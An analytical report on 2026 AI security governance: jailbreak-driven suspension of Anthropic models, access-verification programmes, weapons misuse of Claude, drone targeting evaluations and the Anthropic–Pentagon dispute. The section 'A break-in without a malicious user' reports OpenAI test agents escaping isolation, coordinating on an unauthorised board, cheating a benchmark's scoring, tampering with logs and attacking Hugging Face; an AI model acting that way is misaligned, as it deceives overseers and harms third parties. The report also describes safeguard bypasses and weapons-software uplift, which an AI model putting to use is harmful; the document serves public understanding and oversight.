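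The arrangement lasted three days before the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

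Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. However, Anthropic made this comparison itself, and the government's letter had given no details of its concern.

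Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. For every customer, it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, it began drafting a scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce.

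By November the limit covered less than in April. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to the newer Opus 5, but in early tests it blocked about 60% fewer hacking requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Companies with an enterprise contract can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, without passing the checks for direct access. They get much of the model's defensive value but cannot direct it at a target of their choice.

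Restricting Mythos alone would no longer be enough. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards switched off, scored 81.3% on the same rediscovery test, higher than Mythos 5.1, a restricted model released in September. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5, and only its safeguards make the public version less useful to an attacker. When Anthropic set up its new access programme in October, it included the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

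### Proving that one is a defender

The programme checks identity and occupation before it relaxes the safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it is for | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids |
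| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, now often longer | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team must also provide evidence such as professional certificates or an earlier test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Security firms hired to attack clients' systems need separate approval for that work. Extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference remain banned in every tier, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

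These checks give defenders a better way to show good faith than the statements of permission that Campbell and colleagues studied. Volunteers who maintain free software can also qualify for the programme's lowest tier. But freelancers who carry out authorised attacks for a living can't apply for Red Team Access, because it isn't open to individuals. Approved users may still run into blocks on permitted work.

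Stolen accounts remain a danger, but members must replace their access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. The ShinyHunters intruder who used a stolen key for about three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they stole the next key too. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will stop accepting long-lived keys.

OpenAI started its equivalent of Project Glasswing, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months earlier, in February 2026. Individuals could go through an automated identity check, while organisations had a limited partnership scheme, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI then added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model adapted for security work, and a month later GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Decoder described three levels of access: the public model with standard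 restrictions, a middle level with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. OpenAI presents the scheme as a way to judge the person and setting as well as the request.

At first, Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly in how many people they gave access to. Neowin contrasted the few companies Anthropic had chosen with the thousands of developers to whom OpenAI was opening GPT-5.4-Cyber. The companies' policies have since become more similar. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure, and Anthropic now takes applications from individuals. Both also want to see what verified users do. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models for customers who don't let it keep their data, and Anthropic requires most members to let it keep theirs.

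One remaining difference is that the US government takes part in reviewing every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access. A European grid operator that wants this tier for its testers therefore depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company.

### Whether the head start was worth having

Anthropic justifies Glasswing by the kind of delay that Helen Toner calls an "adaptation buffer". In April the company predicted that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread, possibly to people who would not handle them safely. They spread quickly among leading developers. By mid-May the UK institute had found that GPT-5.5 was also far ahead of the earlier trend, though the newer version of Mythos did better. Mythos's lead over its nearest rival was therefore only about five weeks, and the public could already use GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's ordinary restrictions.

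Critics can point to this as proof that holding Mythos back achieved little. Supporters can answer that defenders needed the model first because the lead would be short, but that answer holds only if defenders fixed many flaws in the time they had. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Those flaws still had to be fixed, and CyberScoop described patching as the bottleneck. It cited a joint report by three security organisations, which predicted that attackers using AI would probably overwhelm organisations in the near term by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

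In June, users of Claude Security, which ran on the publicly available model Opus 4.8, had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. At that rate, 10,000 repairs would take about 100 days, longer than the nine weeks between Glasswing's launch and the release of Fable 5. The comparison is rough because the two sets of flaws are different and some repairs are much harder than others. Still, it suggests that by June defenders lacked people and tools for repairs more than they lacked access to the strongest model. Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In August it offered open-source developers $35 million in credits to help them fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

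The prediction that attackers would overwhelm defenders has only partly come true so far. Attacks have become faster, but the one Unit 42 investigated did not depend on newly found flaws. Anthropic's September report also included no detected cases of hacking with Mythos-class models, which suggests that restricted access and classifiers worked for the models they covered.

Organisations outside Glasswing worried about falling behind. They benefited when a partner repaired software they also used, but nobody was using Mythos to check code that only they ran. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that many spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Some waited six months, until applications opened in October, though defenders approved by OpenAI had an alternative well before then. For most of those left out, the harm was probably a delay of weeks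 or months in finding flaws. No one has shown how many break-ins the delay caused, if any.

The worry about concentrated power has held up better. In April Anthropic alone decided which banks and security firms would be the first to see flaws in widely used software. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were launch partners, while their smaller competitors had to wait. Anthropic proposed that an independent body might eventually take over this work, but the US government gained the most influence over access. In June it shut off two models in one evening, and then approved American organisations before foreign ones. Wider access has weakened the charge of favouritism, since published criteria are fairer than invitations, but companies still write the criteria.

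The suspicion that Anthropic had a commercial motive resembles the reaction to GPT-2, when critics accused OpenAI of using danger as publicity. Paulo Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the restricted launch a departure from how companies had released their leading proprietary models. The restriction cost Anthropic nine weeks of general sales. But the credits introduced large customers to a product that they would later have to pay for, and blocking distillation protects Anthropic from competitors as well as protecting the public from unguarded copies. Anthropic probably had both commercial and safety motives. Unlike OpenAI in 2019, it also had a government laboratory's tests showing that the model could do much of what the company feared, and those results would justify caution even if Anthropic also wanted publicity.

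When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that no safeguard would be perfect. Within days, the government learned of a narrow bypass found by Amazon, but by the end of June nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

### A break-in without a malicious user

All these limits are designed to address danger from people outside the company. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in environments that were supposed to be separate and isolated.

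OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an independent evaluator, and one from the safety group Redwood Research to spend six days at the company investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

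The investigators had only six days to reconstruct the behaviour of 1,200 agents. They worked on OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Fortune (2026) reported that their analysis ran to 91 pages and that OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day.

This was not misuse under Anderljung and Hazell's definition, because no person intended the harm. An identity check would have found only OpenAI's own staff, and there was no customer account to ban. Restricting the release would not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. Developers often switch safeguards off when they measure hacking ability, because the safeguards would otherwise affect the result. The most dangerous version of a model may therefore be the one running inside the laboratory,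 where developers have to rely on isolation and live monitoring instead of the classifiers used in the public version.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). If the state wins, a developer could be liable for failing to contain a model it has never released. Glasswing governed who outside Anthropic could use Mythos, so it did not protect against that kind of failure.

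### Restricting what the models discover

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced limits on their models' discoveries as well as on the models themselves. The models had helped to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping people develop new attacks. They had informed the government, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

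A classifier can stop a customer from asking Mythos to look for a weakness, but once somebody has written the weakness down, another expert could exploit it without any model. Anthropic had recognised this in April, when it published hashes instead of descriptions of unfixed software flaws. Those descriptions can be released once the software's maker issues a fix. But if a weakness lies in an encryption method that many products share, each product may need a replacement, which can take years.

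According to a New York Times report that Digg summarised in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the US National Security Agency asked the companies to go further by pausing this research and leaving any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. GPT-5.5 approached Mythos quickly, which supports her argument. Keeping the details from attackers for a while is sensible, but the people who design replacements need enough detail to start work before somebody else makes the same discovery.

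## Weapons software written with a public model

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes six cases in which people used Claude to work on conventional weapons such as missiles, armed drones and the systems that aim them. Three cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Anthropic's usage policy already banned weapons development. According to the company, all six cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which it sells to the public, rather than Mythos, which it restricted mainly because of its hacking ability.

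Governments, United Nations panels and private investigators usually uncover weapons programmes like these through recovered hardware and public records. A model's developer can notice one earlier, while engineers are still writing the software, but it sees only the work they do with its model.

### A rocket test in Yemen

The group in northern Yemen was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres at more than five times the speed of sound. It used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, which steers a weapon and keeps it stable in flight. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the group's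 requests.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, since within hours the group asked Claude to help work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon and reports no test of the two larger missiles.

The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, commented independently on the case in *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026). It places the group in territory controlled by the Houthis, the armed movement that rules much of northern Yemen. It says this is the first public case on this scale in which a non-state group replaced an engineering team with a commercial coding agent. It argues that a shortage of trained engineers used to keep such groups from developing advanced weapons, and that AI can now make up for that shortage.

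Anthropic found that the people in its weapons-development cases already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. In Yemen, Claude seems to have done the work of programmers for a group that already understood rockets. That was considerable help, but the case doesn't show that a model can enable novices to build missiles.

The marginal risk also depends on what the group could already do. XCEPT, a research programme on cross-border conflict, reports that the Houthis have fired missiles and drones at targets up to 2,600 km away and make many of their weapons inside Yemen from smuggled and imported parts. If the group was working for the Houthis, which Anthropic does not say, a missile with a range of 2,000 km would not extend their reach. Better guidance software could still make their weapons more accurate and reduce their dependence on foreign engineers.

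### A drone swarm built by freelancers

One of the Russian cases is closer to what people usually mean by an autonomous weapon. A small team set out to build a swarm of explosive drones that would select targets, including people, attack them and detonate without a human decision. A small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The weapon would therefore have contained a language model as well as software written by one.

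The team trained its image-recognition system on combat footage from Ukraine to classify what it saw as "enemy" or "friendly", and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as the demonstration target. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not describe the swarm flying or carrying out an attack.

Anthropic judged that the team were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not part of the Russian state. They claimed funding from the defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The project began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers cases it disrupted up to August, so the team had at most three and a half months before the disruption.

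Russia was probably well ahead of the freelancers. CSIS (2026), a think tank in Washington, concluded in April that the country had likely already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found that they lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power on board to make their own decisions. It was new for a few freelancers to think they could build such a weapon with a commercial coding tool, but their swarm would not have given Russia an entirely new kind of weapon.

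### Planning, buying and paperwork

The other four cases involved less dramatic work:

| User | Purpose | What Claude helped to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | Win approval for a system that protects ships from torpedoes | A specification, a proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the control software |
| A defence researcher in China | Plan how to jam radar and suppress air defences | Twelve versions of a planning program |
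| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Buy goods with civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers | Supplier searches, requests for quotes and tender documents |
| A defence intelligence writer in China | Study foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials, including a 23-page report |

The air-defence program is the most alarming of these. Partway through, its user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, major air bases and anti-aircraft missile batteries. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The change suggests that the user had a war over Taiwan in mind, though a scenario in a planning program is far from an order to attack.

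Much of the rest was office work. The torpedo-defence user had Claude play a hostile expert, criticise the proposal and then help to improve it. The Moscow manager, who was arranging the construction of a hospital for a National Guard unit, used Claude for jobs that would take a purchasing clerk hours. Claude probably saved these users a lot of time, but it's much harder to say whether it gave Russia or China a military capability they would otherwise have lacked.

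### Anthropic as the only source

Everything public about what these six users did with Claude comes from Anthropic, and GNET's analysis takes its facts from the company's report. The National (2026) quoted an unnamed user on X who complained that nobody could verify Anthropic's claims and that the media repeated them without asking meaningful questions. The first complaint is fair, because readers can't verify the claims. However, Anthropic shared information about the Yemeni group with governments and companies, and some of them may have been able to check it.

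Anthropic's motives are as mixed here as they were when it reported on malware. It uses the findings to argue that democracies should protect their lead in AI chips, which would also slow its Chinese competitors. Its account seems more credible because it reports a failed test and no fielded weapon, details that make the story less alarming. Still, a single company found the cases, judged them and decided what to publish. The Florida radio station WDBO noted in its coverage that experts have called on governments to regulate AI and not rely on the industry to police itself.

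### Simulated attacks

Anthropic's Jacob Klein said in Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software a year earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same day as the threat report, describes tests of the current abilities of several Claude models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

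In the main test, a model had to write software that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle on a road 300 to 450 metres away. After each launch, it received the result and flight data and could revise its program before the next. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in total. The researchers varied the vehicle's movement, visibility and surroundings, and gave every model the same scenarios.

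| Model | Parked, easily visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All 540 launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

When the vehicle was a dull colour, only Opus 5 hit it at all, on 8% of launches. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, evasive or surrounded by decoys.

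Opus 5's overall figure of 20% depends heavily on which settings the researchers chose. The easiest setting produced 48 of its roughly 108 hits. The percentages also count every launch, including those a model used to find its mistakes. A program that missed twice, was corrected, and then hit ten times would score 83%, even though the finished version never missed. The scores therefore understate how well the final software worked in the settings where a model eventually solved the problem.

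The samples are small too. Each setting had 60 launches but only five independent trials, because the model keeps revising the same program over the 12 launches in a trial. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos Preview on the parked vehicle could easily be luck, and so could the one between Kimi K3, with about nine hits in total, and Sonnet 5, with about four. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 both trail the leading models by too much for luck to explain.

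Opus 5's lead over both Mythos models matters when deciding which models to limit, because restricting Mythos won't stop people from generating drone software if a model on general sale writes it at least as well.

The models did better at dropping weights from a drone. Anthropic counted a flight as a success if the median miss was within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Against a fixed, marked target, Kimi K3 succeeded on 83% of flights and Sonnet 5 on 92%, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5 almost never failed. When the target moved at about jogging pace, Opus 5 and Mythos Preview succeeded on about three-quarters of flights and Kimi K3 on 53%. When the target weaved in gusty wind, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights and no other model exceeded 7%.

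A third test required the drone to reach a destination while its satellite navigation failed or gave false positions. Every model except Sonnet 5 could complete the route when navigation worked. When the signal dropped out near the end, Opus 5 arrived within five metres on about a third of flights, while Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 ended up more than 100 metres away. No model succeeded in the hardest setting. Kimi K3 had been close behind on another task but did badly on this one, so no single figure describes how far open-weight models lag.

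### What a simulation leaves out

Anthropic concedes that nothing replaces testing on real hardware. Its simulated images were much simpler than real camera images, and in the strike test the researchers marked the target for the model at the start. In other ways the task was harder than it might be in practice, since some real drones have better cameras or separate target-tracking equipment. The Yemeni group had also run flight simulations, and its rocket still seems to have failed, though Anthropic does not report the cause.

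Anthropic argues that the results are "a floor rather than a ceiling" because the models worked without the internet, finished code to borrow or an engineer's help. I think this is right about the software, since a person working with Opus 5 could probably do better than Opus 5 by itself. The argument is weaker for weapons, which also need materials, manufacturing and working explosives. Anthropic expects these to remain important constraints for now.

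Anthropic also didn't measure uplift directly, which would require comparing engineers who had a model with similar engineers who didn't. The company points out that real users were already "successfully using models for this kind of work". But the threat report shows only that they obtained software they wanted, since the only weapon it describes as field-tested apparently failed.

### Finding the target

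Anthropic's study also tested how well models can identify and locate people, which an attacker has to do before attacking them. In one exercise, models read invented social-media posts from two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. Mythos Preview did best, and Kimi K3 was about as good as the leading models on the easy and medium cases. A typical case contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes.

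The models also had to guess where 6,000 photographs were taken. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km, compared with 181 km for Opus 5 and 385 km for Kimi K3. Elite players of GeoGuessr, an online location-guessing game, have a median error of 151 km, but on different pictures, so the comparison is rough.

In a third exercise, models tried to locate 1,697 anonymised Twitter users from a week of their posts. The best model had a median error of about 20 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 users (8%), at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre of home, though Anthropic thinks 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses.

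An error of 20 km is too large for aiming a weapon. These abilities are a more immediate danger to protesters and dissidents, whom a government may want to identify and watch. The study did not test whether a model could locate someone on a battlefield in near-real time.

### Drone-Bench

A separate project combined finding a person with flying a drone. In Project Pilot, Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, on the task of finding a particular person in an office and following them. The drone carried no weapon. Andon Labs turned the task into a test called Drone-Bench, which has five parts:

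1. Build a map of the office from video.
2. Work out the drone's position on the map.
3. Fly between rooms.
4. Recognise the person from a reference photo.
5. Follow them.

Staff at Andon Labs, who know AI well but are not full-time roboticists, first solved each part with the help of coding agents, and their results became the baseline. Andon Labs then tested 15 models from three developers on simulated versions of the parts, without giving Anthropic access to the test. Newer models generally got further. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the baseline on four of the five parts in the best of ten runs, but on only three on average. It reached about 47% of the baseline on mapping.

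On a real drone, Fable 5's software recognised and followed a person noticeably better than the baseline did. But it could not get from room to room because its map was wrong, and it once flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. Anthropic regards mapping as the missing capability and expects the whole task to be within reach once a model can do it. That's plausible, since the other parts already work. But the models' average results have trailed their best by about six months, so a first complete success wouldn't mean the software was dependable.

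The test covered only slow flight with a few people on one office floor, but the equipment was ordinary. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* summarised an account of the evaluation that emphasised the cheap consumer drone and the widely available models.

In both sets of tests, the models wrote programs that flew the drone. A model can also fly one directly, choosing each movement from what the camera shows. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* found that small open models navigated well but were bad at following the required protocol and at stopping when they should. Such lapses would be dangerous in a weapon, though they might not deter someone who didn't much care whom it hit.

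### Drawing the line around weapons work

Anthropic responded to the six cases with bans and new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It expects the classifiers to be imperfect because the engineering is dual-use, but thinks it is better to start with them and improve them than to leave the risk unaddressed.

Anthropic could more easily draw a boundary around nuclear weapons than around drone software, because many civilians write software for drones but few need to know how to develop a nuclear weapon. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year probing Claude for dangerous knowledge. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.

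*Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) describes one such project, in which an AI model wrote every line of code for a drone control station. The station tracks a flight on a map and plans and carries out missions, and Burke demonstrated it on a real drone. A classifier that blocked this work would also block people who survey crops or inspect bridges with drones. These people surely far outnumber weapons builders, so most of the blocked requests would probably be legitimate here too.

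The wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is for a weapon. The Russian team's software had a category for people, but a rescue drone searching for a lost hiker needs one too. The project's purpose was clear from the footage from Ukraine, the command to detonate, and the labeling of people and vehicles as enemies or friends. Knowing who the users were would not have been enough to identify it, because eight of the team's nine accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work. Some requests for weapons software come from governments' armed forces, and whether those count as misuse depends on the customer and the contract.

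Procurement is even harder for a classifier to detect. Anthropic noted that the Moscow manager's requests for quotes, supplier searches and tender documents each seemed "individually mundane". One purchase was of German magnetometers, instruments that measure magnetic fields, which the manager said were for civilian biomedical work. In briefings to a director, however, the manager openly described the procurement routes as a way around European trade controls, which a classifier could hardly have learned from a request for a price.

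As with hacking, a developer can learn more from a whole project than from a single request. But that requires keeping and examining more of its customers' conversations, nearly all of which have nothing to do with weapons. The case for doing this is stronger for weapons than for propaganda, because the possible harm includes deaths and later defences are unreliable. XCEPT found that the Houthis' supply network had survived major strikes, and that only coordinated action by several states could meaningfully constrain it.

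A ban can also come after users already have tools that don't depend on the banned model. The Chinese air-defence researcher was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude, and a ban by Anthropic could not affect that model. By the time Anthropic banned the Yemeni group, the group had built a simulation toolkit that works offline and without Claude.

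## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US government broke with Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on military use of Claude, which prohibited fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When freelancers build a weapon with Claude, Anthropic can close their accounts, and that usually ends the matter. But the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could respond by making other companies stop using Claude.

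### The contract and its two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found no sign that the Pentagon saw Anthropic as a security risk at the time. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

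Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could enforce these two prohibitions only through the contract. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the system that produced them could not block anything.

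In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Anthropic refused, unlike other developers, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

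Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

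### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called partly autonomous weapons, such as those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely", might also prove critical. But he objected to using these now because today's leading models are not reliable enough and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

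In the California case, the government did not dispute that language models can behave in ways their developers did not intend, or that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Anthropic's later drone tests, in which no model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive vehicle, also fit Amodei's argument. But the researchers had chosen the targets, so the tests didn't measure how often a model would pick the wrong one.

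Amodei's statement gave neither an error rate for current models nor one he would accept. Without a threshold, the Pentagon could not tell when the exception might end, or whether Anthropic would keep changing the standard. The reliability argument also gets weaker as models improve. Amodei also argued that these weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, a reason that may last longer.

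Amodei defended the surveillance exception mainly by arguing that a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent the surveillance he feared. US agencies can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life. The exception protected only Americans, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

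Amodei presented both exceptions as limits on areas of use. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The Pentagon disputed this, citing two episodes.

Anthropic and the Pentagon held a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who conducted the talks, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The Northern District of California treated this as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Anthropic may have intended it as such an offer, but an officer who had to call a supplier during an attack could reasonably see the requirement as giving the company a veto.

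In the second episode, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon before the break that the company had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

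### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied that the department wanted either of the prohibited uses. According to Common Dreams, he said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called the demand to allow all lawful purposes a "simple, common-sense request" and said it would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations.

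On this view, the law limits what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth told Anthropic that his other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026) later defended this position for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argued that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

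This argument is serious because voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they can't remove Amodei. It is less clear why the Pentagon would fight so hard over two uses it said it did not want. It may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent, since a supplier that wins two exceptions may ask for a third.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the two sides may also have meant different things by the same words. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei's example of it was the legal purchase of data. "Human involvement" could mean that a person approves every target, or only that a person launches a drone that then finds its own targets. Anthropic told Fortune that the Pentagon's last offer looked like a compromise but contained language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

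### The break and the designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even activity unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to impose this ban.

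The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March and notified Anthropic the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Other agencies had already begun to drop Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear weapons questions, sent the company stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts or questions. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood, while its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. The potential loss helps explain why the company sued over the designation after offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

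### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Lin suspended the President's order, Hegseth's order and one designation on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

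The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation. By then the United States was at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

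The final rulings went in opposite directions:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
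| Does it cover Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Too late to be constitutional | Prompt enough, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

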